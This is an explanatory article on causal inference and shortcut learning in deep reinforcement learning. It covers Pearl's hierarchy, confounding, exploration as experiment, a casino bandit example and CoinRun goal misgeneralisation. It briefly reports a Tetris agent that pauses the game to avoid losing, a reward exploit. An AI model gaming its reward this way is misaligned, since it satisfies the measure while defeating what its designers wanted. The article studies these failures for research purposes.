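# Causal learning and shortcut learning in deep reinforcement learning

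## Correlation, causation and learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in future. Deep reinforcement learning does this with neural networks. Most other machine learning uses existing records. A network that learns to recognise cows from photographs, for example, has no effect on what the photographs show. An agent's actions change its environment, so part of its data comes from something like an experiment.

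In deep reinforcement learning, causal learning means learning what causes what. Shortcut learning means learning a rule that works only because two things happened to occur together during training. Researchers disagree about how much acting on the world protects an agent from learning shortcuts, partly because they conflate different questions.

### Seeing and doing

Correlations often mislead because of a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables correlate even if neither affects the other. The Wall Street Journal printed an example from the work of Judea Pearl, a UCLA computer scientist who developed much of the modern mathematics of causation. A shop's new manager, Charlie, raised the price of toothpaste, and a month later sales of toothpaste, dental floss and cookies had dropped. Charlie could not have foreseen this from the old sales figures, because the previous manager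 had changed prices only when the competition did. Competitors' prices were the confounder, affecting both the shop's price and customers' reasons to stay or leave. This time customers left because Charlie raised the price when competitors had not.

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives a numerical example of the same problem, using an invented drug. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to the disease. Resistant patients usually have high blood pressure, and doctors usually give the drug to people with high blood pressure. All resistant patients survive with the drug, and 70% survive without it. Of the other patients, none survive with the drug, and 30% survive without it. The drug looks excellent in the records, where 74% of the patients who took it lived, compared with only 32% of those who did not. Yet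 survival would be 25% if everybody took it and 40% if nobody did. The records mislead because the doctors' habit makes resistant patients almost three quarters of the treated group, though they are only a quarter of the population.

The do-operator is the notation for this difference. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y among the cases in which X happened to be x. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y after an intervention, which sets X to x from outside instead of letting its usual causes set it. A structural causal model has one equation per variable, giving its value as a function of its direct causes and some background noise. Intervening on X means replacing its equation with the constant x and leaving every other equation alone. For the drug, the probability of survival given treatment is 0.74 and the probability given do(treatment) is 0.25. *Towards Causal Representation Learning*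 (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with open umbrellas, which are good evidence of rain even though closing them does not stop it.

A causal graph is a picture of such a model, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. In the drug example, arrows run from resistance to blood pressure, from blood pressure to the drug, and from both the drug and resistance to survival. The drug is therefore connected to survival both by a direct arrow, which represents the drug's own effect, and by an indirect path that runs back through blood pressure to resistance and then to survival. Intervening on the drug removes the arrow from blood pressure to the drug, which breaks the indirect path.

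Sometimes the graph shows that records are enough. If the hospital noted everyone's blood pressure (Z), an analyst can compare patients within each blood-pressure group and then average over the groups as they occur in the whole population:

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(Y | X = x, Z = z) P(Z = z)

In the example, 23.75% of people have high blood pressure, and all of them survive on the drug. About 1.6% of the remaining 76.25% survive on it. The weighted sum is 25%, which is exactly the survival rate an experiment would find. But the calculation is reliable only if the causal graph is correct. If the doctors had been reacting to something nobody recorded, the confounding would have remained, and collecting more of the same records would not have removed it.

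### Pearl's three levels

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) sorted questions about cause and effect into three levels. We can ask a question about the invented drug at each level.

| Level | Activity | Question about the drug | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Seeing | How many of the patients who took it survived? | 74% |
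| Intervention | Doing | How many would survive if everybody took it? | 25% |
| Counterfactual | Imagining | Of the untreated patients who died, how many would have lived had they taken it? | About 2% |

No experiment could give the last answer, since nobody can revive the dead patients and treat them. Bareinboim and colleagues computed it from the full set of equations. They also proved that, for almost all causal models in a precise mathematical sense, data from one level do not determine the answers at higher levels. The blood-pressure calculation answers a question one level above its data only because the analyst supplies the graph, which the records alone would not have provided.

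Pearl placed deep networks at the level of association, alongside textbook curve-fitting. A common objection was that curve-fitting maximises fit, whereas deep learning tries not to fit its data too closely. Pearl answered that the objective makes no difference. A system that optimises some property of the observed data, with no reference to the world outside them, stays at the level of association however much data it has.

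This argument applies to passive learners, which train on recorded data without choosing any of the actions in it. It applies much less clearly to agents. In the same paper, Pearl remarked that a child learns the effects of interventions by playing with things, and that AI planners gain interventional knowledge by carrying out their actions.

### Shortcuts in neural networks

Image classification shows how a learner that has only associations to rely on can go wrong. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images that followed this pattern, but no better than random guessing on images that didn't, because it had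 learned to classify objects by their position and ignore their appearance.

At least three rules fit the training images equally well: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the images favours shape over the other two, although people assume it is the intended rule. The network's design and the data together determine which rule it learns. A convolutional network could not have used position here, because it processes a shape in much the same way wherever it appears.

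Position was a spurious correlation, a regularity that holds in the training data but does not reflect the cause that matters for the task. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on such a correlation, so it works in training but fails when the correlation breaks. Testing on more data of the same sort cannot expose a shortcut, so the tester has to break the correlation on purpose.

Such shortcuts also occur outside toy problems. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia from chest X-rays at several hospitals but did surprisingly badly at new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and pneumonia rates differed between hospitals. The hospital was a confounder because it affected both the presence of the token on the scan and, through its mix of patients, the probability of disease.

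They also count it as a shortcut when a program learned to pause Tetris to avoid losing instead of learning to play. This behaviour is better classed separately as a "reward exploit", meaning behaviour that produces reward but is not what the designers wanted. Pausing does prevent a loss, so the program had learned the relevant causal fact correctly, and the fault was in what its designers had rewarded.

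### The reinforcement learning loop

*Causal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), sets out the standard formal account. At each step the environment is in some state s. The agent takes an action a and receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). The agent's policy, π, is its rule for choosing actions from what it observes. The agent aims for a high return, which is the sum of all future rewards, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

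Value is expected return. V(s) is the return to expect from state s under a given policy, and Q(s, a) is the return to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. For the best possible policy, these values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) max_a′ Q*(s′, a′)

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available next. This lets an agent learn about distant consequences one step at a time, as value passes backwards from the states where reward arrives to the states that lead to them.

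Often the agent sees only part of the state. For example, someone playing a video game has to infer which way an object is moving from the picture on the screen. A neural network also keeps only some of the information available to it. The part it keeps and uses is its state representation, and a shortcut can arise there, as in the example with the stars and moons.

An agent that always took the action with the best record so far could miss better ones, so it has to explore. The simplest method, ε-greedy, takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the one with the best record. Each random action is also a small randomised trial, because nothing in the environment influenced the choice.

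On-policy algorithms update only on data from the current policy, while off-policy algorithms also use data from earlier or other policies. In online learning, the agent gathers data by acting, whereas in offline learning it works from a fixed dataset, usually one that others gathered. Most experiments on causal and shortcut learning use DQN or PPO. DQN (deep Q-network) trains a neural network to estimate Q for every available action and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. It is off-policy because it stores past steps in a memory and trains on random samples from it. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the policy directly, making an action more likely if it turned out better than expected and less likely if it turned out worse. It trains on fresh data from the current policy and limits each update so that the policy does not change much at once.

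The term "off-policy" covers causally very different cases. DQN's replay memory contains actions by earlier versions of the same agent, which chose them using the same kind of observations. In hospital records, the actions were chosen by doctors, who may have used information that was never recorded.

### What the dispute is about

If acting separates the second level from the first, an agent would seem to belong on the second. *The seven tools of causal inference with reflections on machine learning* (2018), a blog commentary on Pearl's ideas, placed reinforcement learning there, along with a chess player's question about what will happen if they move their knight. It added that such systems tend to work in very well-defined environments. Bareinboim and colleagues likewise list reinforcement learning beside intervention in their table of the hierarchy, and supervised learning beside association.

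Pearl (2019), in *On the Interpretation of do(x)*, asked whether reinforcement learning can match causal models in predicting the effects of interventions, and gave a "qualified YES". During training, the agent evaluates many quantities of the form E[Y | do(action), s], where Y is the stream of future payoffs, so it learns the consequences of only the actions it tried.

His example has an agent that has learned how manipulating Z affects both X and Y, and now needs the effect of setting X, which it has never done. Under one causal graph the answer follows from what it already has:

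P(y | do(x)) = P(y, x | do(z)) / P(x | do(z))

Under another graph, no algorithm can find the answer without manipulating X itself. An agent without a causal model cannot tell which of the two situations it is in.

Schölkopf and colleagues reached a similar position two years later. They wrote that reinforcement learning sometimes estimates do-probabilities directly, as on-policy learning does for the interventions that the policy specifies. They added that a policy is a softer intervention than fixing a variable at a constant, because it usually lets the action depend on the state. The causal issues "become subtle" in off-policy learning, especially when learning from a fixed batch of observations. Although their paper is often a useful counterweight to Pearl's earlier one, Pearl and Schölkopf's group agree that acting yields causal knowledge but does not automatically yield a general causal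 model.

In *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that standard methods rely on associations learned from experience, without understanding the mechanisms behind them. One of their examples is a doctor who prescribes aggressive treatment on sensing that a case is severe. Severe cases end badly whatever the treatment, so the records make a helpful treatment look harmful. If U is the hidden severity, the records give an average reward weighted by P(u | s, a), whereas the effect of the action requires weighting by P(u | s). The objection is sound for learning from the doctor's records, but it does not apply to an agent that chooses its own actions from what it observes, because the hidden severity can then affect the choice only through those observations.

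Their other example, a self-driving car that trains in sunny California and might come to associate a blue sky with safety, is harder to dismiss. It is a thought experiment and proves nothing about actual cars, but neither Pearl's concession nor Schölkopf and colleagues' argument rules it out. The car could learn exactly what braking and steering do in California and still base its driving on the colour of the sky.

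So the dispute contains three questions, and one agent may deserve a different answer to each.

Pearl's "qualified YES" addresses whether an agent learns what its actions do. The answer depends on who chose the actions in the data and what they could see when they chose.

An agent can learn the effects of its actions without learning which features of a situation matter. Schölkopf and colleagues write the quantity that Q-values estimate as P(return | state, do(action)). The do-operator applies only to the action, while the state is merely observed. An agent can therefore be at the level of intervention about its actions but at the level of association about features of the state, such as the sky. They also observe that trained agents are often brittle, at least when data are limited, when there are tiny changes to how the environment looks or works.

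A reinforcement learning agent may or may not learn to experiment, that is, to press a lever to find out what it does rather than because pressing it has been rewarded before. Schölkopf and colleagues cite work in developmental psychology arguing that discovering causal relationships takes experimenting, and they suggest building environments in which an agent must experiment. Pearl's restriction to actions tried in training would limit an agent with that skill less, since it could try the missing action.

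## What an agent learns by choosing its own actions

Records of people's actions mislead when a hidden factor influenced both the actions and their outcomes. An agent that chooses its own actions can avoid this problem by making choices that no hidden factor affects. The simplest way is to choose at random, as in a randomized clinical trial.

### Why random choice removes confounding

*Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) compares a clinical trial with doctors' everyday prescribing. In its example, doctors give an expensive drug mostly to wealthier patients, who eat better and would have recovered without it. Wealth is then a confounder, and the doctors' records make the drug look more effective than it is.

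A trial replaces the doctors' judgement with something like a coin toss. In a structural causal model, the equation for treatment then no longer contains wealth. Nothing about a patient affects the coin, so wealthy patients make up about the same share of the treated and untreated groups. The same goes for every other characteristic, including those nobody has thought of. If the two groups' outcomes then differ by more than chance would explain, the drug must be the reason.

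The argument is short in symbols. Let U stand for everything hidden that affects the outcome Y. Among the cases with action a, the probability of Y is

P(Y | A = a) = Σ_u P(Y | a, u) P(u | a)

Confounding enters through the last factor, because the people who received a may be an unusual mix. If the choice was random, knowing the action tells us nothing about u. Then P(u | a) is simply P(u), and the sum becomes

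Σ_u P(Y | a, u) P(u) = P(Y | do(A = a))

In the invented drug example from the previous section, assigning the drug by coin toss would make resistant patients a quarter of each group. The survival rates would then be the true ones, 25% with the drug and 40% without it, even if nobody knew that resistance exists. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that the statistician Ronald Fisher wanted randomisation because researchers often don't know what the hidden factors are, so they cannot correct for them one by one.

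### Exploration compared with a trial

An ε-greedy agent, which usually takes the action with the best record and occasionally a random one, runs something like a small trial in every state it reaches, but it tries some actions far more often than others. With four actions and an ε of 0.1, it takes the action with the best record 92.5% of the time and each of the others 2.5% of the time, or about 25 times in a thousand visits to a state. A trial of four drugs would normally give each drug to a similar number of patients, and so would measure the less promising ones much more precisely. The agent tries the other actions less often because it is also trying to collect reward, which random actions usually reduce.

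The agent also gets experimental data only from the situations it reaches. If a door opens only after five particular actions in a row, and the agent currently prefers a different action at each step, random exploration will open the door about once in a hundred million attempts. The agent will then have very little data on what lies behind the door, although those data are not confounded.

Designers usually lower ε during training, so that the agent acts at random almost all the time at first and almost never later. As a side effect, the agent does most of its experimenting in states that a beginner can reach, and experiments much less by the time it is skilled enough to reach the others.

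The agent's random actions count as experiments, and its favourite actions are also free of confounding, though for a different reason. Both therefore give better evidence of cause and effect than a doctor's records do.

### When seeing and doing agree

Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, set out the reason. Their Lemma 1 says that if X includes all the direct causes of an action A, then

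P(Y | X = x, do(A = a)) = P(Y | X = x, A = a)

If x contains everything that influenced the choice and nothing that the action affected, then once we know x, seeing the action and setting it give the same prediction. The argument is the one for randomisation, applied separately to each group of cases that share the same x. Within a group, knowing the action tells us nothing more about the hidden factors u, so P(u | x, a) = P(u | x). An intervention would cut the arrows from X to A, but these arrows make no difference when X is fixed.

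An ε-greedy agent's choices depend on what it observes and on a random draw. The draw is not among its observations, but it affects nothing except the action, so it cannot be a confounder. Rewards and next states come after the action and therefore cannot have caused it. This leaves no route for a misleading correlation between the action and what follows. For an online agent with observed state S, it follows that

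P(R | S, do(A)) = P(R | S, A)

The same holds for the next state. It also holds for Q-values, since the Bellman equation builds Q-values from rewards and transitions. An agent that estimates Q-values in the ordinary way is estimating the effects of interventions, even if its program does not represent causation.

So a randomised trial needs chance both to remove confounding and to provide a comparison, while an online agent needs random exploration only for the comparison. If the agent always made the same choice in a given state, it would estimate the effect of that choice correctly but learn nothing about the alternatives.

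Schulte and Poupart call the condition that matters observation-equivalence. The policy that generated the data and the policy the agent is learning must use the same observations, though they may respond to them differently. Online learning meets this condition even when it is off-policy, as with DQN, because earlier versions of the agent saw the same kind of input. On-policy learning meets it because the two policies are the same. Learning from other people's records can also meet it if everything relevant was visible. For example, DeepMind first trained its Go program, AlphaGo, on games by human masters, and a Go board has no hidden information. The remaining problematic case is offline, off-policy learning when part of the state is hidden.

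Hidden information is harmless unless it influenced the agent's choice. For example, if a hockey player doesn't know that the goalie is injured, the injury cannot affect the decision to shoot, and the player's scoring record correctly averages over injured and healthy goalies. If an agent acts on what it saw ten steps ago, however, those earlier observations are among the causes of its action, so the learner has to take them into account too. Schulte and Poupart do this by including the agent's current beliefs about the hidden part of the state, which summarise what it has seen so far.

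Schulte and Poupart (2025) gave the published version of the paper a more cautious title, *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?* They ask whether the learner could execute the policy that produced the data. For example, a learner cannot execute "shoot if you feel fit" if it has no information about fitness. This condition is clearer than the word "online" because it shows that the result depends on what the learner and the agent that produced the data could each observe.

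### The coach and the injured player

In Schulte and Poupart's running example, a player close to the goal has to decide whether to shoot. The player's health affects both the decision and the chance of scoring. The player knows whether they are injured, but a coach who learns from match data does not.

The following numbers are invented. Half the players are healthy. Healthy players shoot at 80% of their chances and score with 30% of their shots. Injured players shoot at 20% of their chances and score with 10% of their shots. In 1,000 chances, the healthy players take 400 shots and score 120 goals, while the injured players take 100 shots and score 10. The coach sees 130 goals from 500 shots, or 0.26 goals per shot.

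Now suppose a coin toss decides who shoots. Of 500 shots, healthy players take about 250 and score 75 goals, and injured players take about 250 and score 25, for an average of 0.20 goals per shot. The coach's figure is too high because healthy players took 80% of the shots in the match data but make up only half of the squad.

The players themselves do not have this problem. A healthy player scores with 30% of shots whether they chose to shoot or were told to, and an injured player scores with 10% either way. If the team doctor supplied the missing information, the coach could also reach the right answer by weighting each scoring rate by the share of the squad it applies to: 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.20. But Schulte and Poupart admit that it is not entirely clear how useful this correction is in offline learning, because it requires information that the learner lacks.

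Schulte and Poupart's own version is more extreme. Players shoot only when they are healthy, and score only if the goalie is injured, which happens half the time. In the match data, half of shots from close range go in, but only a quarter would if players were ordered to shoot. The slides for their talk *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning* include an invented story in which a real coach, Rick Tocchet of the Vancouver Canucks, gives this order after watching a rival team and then blames his own players for scoring half as often.

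The error carries over to the value of a whole strategy. Schulte and Poupart consider a team that shoots with probability one half whenever it is close to the goal. If a player doesn't shoot, the team has a 50% chance of keeping the puck close to the goal for another try. With the figure from the match data, the value V of being close to the goal satisfies V = 1/4 + V/4, which gives a third of a goal. With the correct figure, V = 1/8 + V/4, which gives a sixth. The Bellman equation doesn't correct the mistake, because it is solved with whatever probabilities are supplied.

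### Questions about what would have happened

Schulte and Poupart split Pearl's third level, the counterfactual, into two. In a what-if question, we know which action the player took and ask how a different action would have turned out. In a hindsight question, we also know how the player's action turned out. The table shows the four resulting levels with the invented numbers above. The third column gives the correct answers for someone who does not know the player's health.

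| Level | Question | Health unknown | Player known to be healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | How often does a shot lead to a goal? | 26% | 30% |
| Intervention | If the player shoots, will they score? | 20% | 30% |
| What-if | The player passed. What if they had taken a shot instead? | 14% | 30% |
| Hindsight | The player passed and the team failed to score. What if they had taken a shot instead? | Cannot be calculated from these numbers | Cannot be calculated from these numbers |

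The answer is 14% because a player who passed was probably injured. Healthy players account for only 20% of the passes, so the chance that a shot would have gone in is 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.14. A player who knows their own health learns nothing new from having passed, so the first three answers are the same. Schulte and Poupart prove that this is true whenever the learner can see the causes of the action. An online agent can therefore answer what-if questions from ordinary conditional probabilities.

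Hindsight questions are different because the outcome can reveal something the agent did not know when it acted. In Schulte and Poupart's example, a healthy player passes and the team scores a moment later. The goalie must have been injured, so the player would certainly have scored with a shot, although the chance at the time was only 50%. But reaching this conclusion requires knowing how the goalie's health affects goals, and an agent's record of actions and rewards may not contain that information.

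A simpler invented case shows why more experience may not help an agent work out what would have happened if it had acted differently. Suppose shots to the left and to the right each go in half the time, and a player shoots left and misses. If the goalie always leaves exactly one side open, a shot to the right would have gone in. If the goalie covers either both sides or neither, a shot to the right would also have missed. An agent that sees only goals and misses gets the same scoring rates in both cases, however often it experiments, because it can never replay a shot and aim at the other side.

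Hindsight is of limited use for choosing actions, since no agent knows the outcome before it acts, but it can help with learning. Schulte and Poupart cite work by Yuewen Sun and colleagues, who used a causal model to work out what would have happened if an agent had acted differently in past situations. Adding these imagined experiences to the training data made agents learn faster.

### When the agent's own inclination is informative

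What-if questions are harder for an agent to answer if it does not know why it is inclined to act a certain way. This is the main exception to the reassuring account so far, and Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate it with a casino example.

Their setting is a multi-armed bandit, the simplest kind of reinforcement learning problem, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown payout rates. The casino has two machines. It has found out that gamblers' choices depend on whether they are drunk and whether the machine is blinking, although the gamblers do not realise this. Sober gamblers go for machine 1 when there is no blinking and machine 2 when there is, and drunk gamblers do the opposite. All four combinations are equally common. The casino can detect them, and it sets the chance of winning accordingly:

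| | Sober, not blinking | Sober, blinking | Drunk, not blinking | Drunk, blinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 10% (usual choice) | 50% | 40% | 20% (usual choice) |
| Machine 2 | 50% | 10% (usual choice) | 20% (usual choice) | 40% |

Gamblers who follow their inclination win 15% of the time on either machine. The law requires a payout rate of at least 30%, so the state sends inspectors, who pay gamblers to play a machine chosen at random. Each machine then pays out (10 + 50 + 40 + 20) / 4 = 30% of the time, so the casino passes the inspection.

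Standard bandit algorithms do no better than the inspectors. Bareinboim and colleagues tried several, including ε-greedy, and after many rounds the algorithms still picked the better machine no more often than a coin toss would, because the two machines are equally good on average. But a gambler can do much better by noticing which machine they are about to play and playing the other. In the table, this strategy has an average payout of 45%, three times what gamblers usually get.

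The strategy works because the gambler's inclination is a clue to the hidden state. A gambler drawn to machine 1 is either sober when the machines aren't blinking or drunk when they are, and in both cases machine 2 pays more. Assigning machines at random breaks the link between the hidden state and the machine played, as a trial is meant to do, but the clue is lost unless someone records which machine the gambler was about to choose.

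Bareinboim and colleagues therefore propose interrupting the agent just before it acts, recording what it intended, and then choosing the action, at random if necessary. The agent should compare the expected payout of each action a across cases where it had the same intention x, which they write as E(Y_a | X = x). In Schulte and Poupart's terms, this is a what-if question.

A test of the idea used Thompson sampling, an algorithm that chooses each machine roughly in proportion to how likely it is to be the best one. The test measured regret, the total payout lost compared with always choosing the better machine. Averaged over 1,000 runs of 1,000 plays each, regret was 150.47 for the standard algorithm and 11.03 for a version that treated the gambler's intention as one more observation. It was 0.94 for the proposed causal version, which also used records of how gamblers had done when following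 their inclinations.

So most of the improvement came from observing the intention. The rest is harder to attribute because the causal version differed in two ways. It started with the records, and it had an extra rule favouring whichever machine looked better so far.

In a second experiment, machine 1 did better in the records, but machine 2 did slightly better in the trial. When gamblers chose for themselves, machine 1 paid out 40% of the time and machine 2 paid out 15%. Under random assignment, the rates were 35% for machine 1 and 37.5% for machine 2. Going against one's inclination was again the best strategy and paid out 45% of the time on average. The three regrets were 83.56, 13.39 and 4.71.

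This is consistent with Lemma 1. The inspectors' 30% is a correct estimate of the effect of playing a machine, averaged over gamblers in every condition, but it is the wrong average for a gambler who has a clue about their own condition. One could say that the intention is another part of the observed state, and that ordinary reinforcement learning works once the agent can see it. Bareinboim and colleagues disagree, arguing that it is not legitimate to condition on every variable, and that working out which ones to use takes more causal understanding than a learner usually has.

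Schulte and Poupart think an artificial agent would rarely be in the gambler's position, because a program's interface defines its possible inputs and therefore what can influence its choices. This argument is convincing for a single program that acts and learns by itself, but less so when a program takes over decisions from people. Bareinboim and colleagues mention doctors who prescribe on gut feeling. A system that replaced their decisions without recording them could lose information that the doctors had picked up but could not explain.

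### Combining records with experiments

The casino example also shows how records and experiments can complement each other. An agent needs to know four payout rates, one for each combination of the machine a gambler intends to play and the machine they actually play. Records of ordinary gambling already contain the two rates for gamblers who follow their inclination, so the agent needs experiments only for the two rates for going against it.

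Even confounded records can narrow down what an experiment might find. Take the coach again. In half of all chances, the player shot, and 26% of those shots went in, which makes 13 goals per 100 chances. In the other half, nobody knows what a shot would have achieved. At worst, none of the missing shots would have gone in, and at best all of them would. So if players always shot, they would score at between 13% and 63% of their chances. In general,

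P(y, a) ≤ P(y | do(a)) ≤ P(y, a) + 1 − P(a)

The true answer of 20% lies inside this range. The range is wide because half the data are missing, and only further assumptions or experiments can narrow it. Still, an agent could use such limits to skip any action whose best case is worse than another action's worst case.

Schulte and Poupart describe a method by Junzhe Zhang and Elias Bareinboim that uses limits of this kind. The agent explores optimistically, judging each policy by the highest value the evidence still allows. Records lower some of these upper limits before the agent has acted, so it wastes less time on poor options. If the agent treated the recorded averages as the actions' true values, it might initially prefer the wrong action and need a lot of experience to recover.

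*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) treats this combination as one of the field's main tasks. It proposes that an agent first learn what it can from offline data, allowing for confounders, and then refine its policy through online experiments. It also claims that causal knowledge is indispensable for the tasks it studies, which goes further than Schulte and Poupart do. The two positions are easier to reconcile than they sound, because many of those tasks involve other people's data or hidden reasons for acting, where Lemma 1 does not apply.

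### The effect of an action and the features of a state

Lemma 1 covers only the effect of an action in a given state, and this limit matters more for shortcut learning than anything in the casino example. An agent can know exactly what an action does in a situation without knowing which part of the situation matters, so the lemma doesn't stop the self-driving car from associating blue skies with safety.

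Suppose injured players always wear white jerseys in practice and healthy players always wear red. An agent that learns from its own shots will find that healthy players in red make 30% of their shots and injured players in white make 10%. Both figures correctly describe the effect of shooting, but "shoot when you are healthy" and "shoot when you are wearing red" fit the agent's experience equally well. On a day when the whole team wears white, a player following the second rule will never shoot, even when healthy.

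More exploration of the usual kind would not help, because choosing shots at random breaks any link between hidden causes and shooting but leaves the link between health and jerseys unchanged. Lemma 1 does not help with a healthy player in white either, because the agent has never encountered one and so cannot estimate the probability from experience. Even where the agent's experience is complete, the guarantee holds only if the learner accounts for every influence on its choice, which a neural network that discards part of its input may not do.

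Schulte and Poupart's argument therefore doesn't fully answer the complaint by da Costa Cunha and colleagues, who recommend that agents concentrate on the variables that affect rewards or transitions. Schulte and Poupart agree that a causal graph would help here, since it shows which variables an agent can safely ignore. For instance, a driver deciding whether to brake can ignore their own brake light. But the agent needs to obtain the graph first, and they say that learning one over the features of the state from the agent's own online experience appears to be a new research topic.

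To find out whether health or the jersey matters, an agent would need to see a healthy player in white or an injured one in red. It can create such a case itself only if one of its actions is to change jerseys.

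## Correlations built into the training environment

In the hockey example, the jerseys matched the players' health before anybody took a shot. Training environments for artificial agents often contain similar correlations, because the program that generates the levels always puts the same two things together. An agent's own habits can also create misleading correlations, but those built into the environment exist before it acts.

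### Two rules with the same reward

Suppose an agent trains on a platform game in which every level has a coin at its right-hand end. "Go to the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" are different rules, but they produce the same moves. If V(π; θ) is the expected return of policy π in level θ, then in every training level

V(π_coin; θ) = V(π_end; θ)

The average returns are therefore also equal, however many levels the agent plays. Reward cannot favour one rule over the other.

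As with the jerseys, random actions do not help, because none of them moves the coin. If touching the coin also ends the level, the agent has little chance to learn how much reward it would get for reaching the end without a coin. Only a change to the level generator can separate the coin from the end of the level.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) defined this formally in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. A proxy goal is one that leads to much the same behaviour as the intended goal in most training levels, but not in some new ones. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal, and distinguishing if some policy optimal for the proxy falls clearly short of the intended goal. In the coin game, every training level is non-distinguishing.

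### The CoinRun experiment

The first experimental evidence came from CoinRun, a real game of this kind that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well agents cope with levels they have never seen. A character starts at the far left and gets past obstacles and enemies to collect a coin, the only source of reward. A program can generate any number of levels, but the coin is always at the far right.

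Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used PPO to train an agent on 100,000 such levels for 200 million time steps. The agent saw only the screen, and the coin was worth 10 points. They then tested it on levels where the coin was in a random reachable place. The agent still avoided the obstacles and enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The result was consistent across training runs with different random seeds.

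This is called goal misgeneralisation, which means that an agent stays competent in new conditions but pursues something that only coincided with the goal in training. If the agent had got stuck or died, that would have been a failure of skill instead. It also differs from a reward exploit like pausing Tetris, because the reward matched what the designers wanted and the agent failed to collect it.

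To define "pursues" formally, Langosco and colleagues asked whether an agent's path was better explained by a goal or by a fixed set of reactions to whatever was nearby. In a simple grid world, their method gave paths that led to the goal's old location a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed. It gave about 7% to paths that wandered at random unless they met a memorised route. But the researchers had constructed these paths to imitate the two kinds of failure, so the test is weak evidence of how well the method would work on trained networks.

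The definition also requires the agent to receive low reward, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues never formally defined "low". This matters in CoinRun because an agent can run into a coin by accident. In a later experiment, *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent that ignored the coin. The small difference could reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, and the trained agent did run straight past coins.

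Langosco and colleagues also examined the two parts of the agent that PPO trains: an actor, which chooses the actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. Across 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor continued through the wall all 114 times it got there. The actor had apparently learned the proxy "move right", while the critic had learned something closer to "be at the wall", even though both had trained on the same rewards and shared part of their network.

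### What a few exceptions are worth

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of the levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation, and doing it in more levels reduced it further.

The lost reward at that point is small. Suppose the coin is away from the end in a share p of training levels, and an agent that runs to the end hits it by accident in a share a of those. Compared with an agent that collects every coin, it loses

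p × (1 − a)

of the available reward, which is at most p. With p at 2% and a at about 55%, as in the 2023 experiment, the loss is 0.9%. In a thousand levels, the agent would meet 20 moved coins and miss nine of them. If it also died in 50 levels, reducing the deaths to 41 would gain as much reward as learning to seek the coin.

The signal is also hard to interpret, because when the agent runs past a coin and the expected reward never comes, nothing indicates that missing the coin was the reason. The agent has to touch one of the rare moved coins, usually by accident, before PPO can make the actions that led to it more likely.

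If p is zero, training cannot favour the coin. If p is small but positive, a perfect optimiser would still learn to seek the coin, because doing so earns slightly more. Real training is imperfect, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues allow it to end with any policy whose average return is within a tolerance ε of the best. With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a policy that follows the proxy everywhere loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level. Its average loss is therefore at most p, so training may end with this policy if p ≤ ε. After training, the same policy could lose almost all of the available return if most levels are distinguishing.

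This proof shows only that goal misgeneralisation is possible, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues also measured how often exceptions had to occur. They built three grid mazes and varied the share of distinguishing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten. The cheese was usually in the top left corner in one maze and on a dish in another. In the third, the agent needed keys to open chests, and only chests gave reward. The table compares these mazes with CoinRun when training levels are drawn at random.

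| Task | Proxy | Share of exceptions that prevented or greatly reduced misgeneralisation |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Run to the right-hand end | 2% (the smallest share tested above zero) |
| Cheese in the corner | Go to the corner | About 10% |
| Keys and chests | Collect keys | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Go to the dish | About 1% |

No single percentage is therefore safe for every task. In the dish maze, much longer training made agents slightly more robust, which fits the idea that the rarest exceptions matter only once an agent has learned almost everything else.

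### Which feature wins

When reward favours neither feature, or favours one only slightly, the feature the agent relies on depends on which is easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues expected agents to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy is simpler or gives more frequent feedback.

One version of the key task is an example of frequent feedback. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Picking up a key comes before opening a chest, so in training it was an earlier sign of reward.

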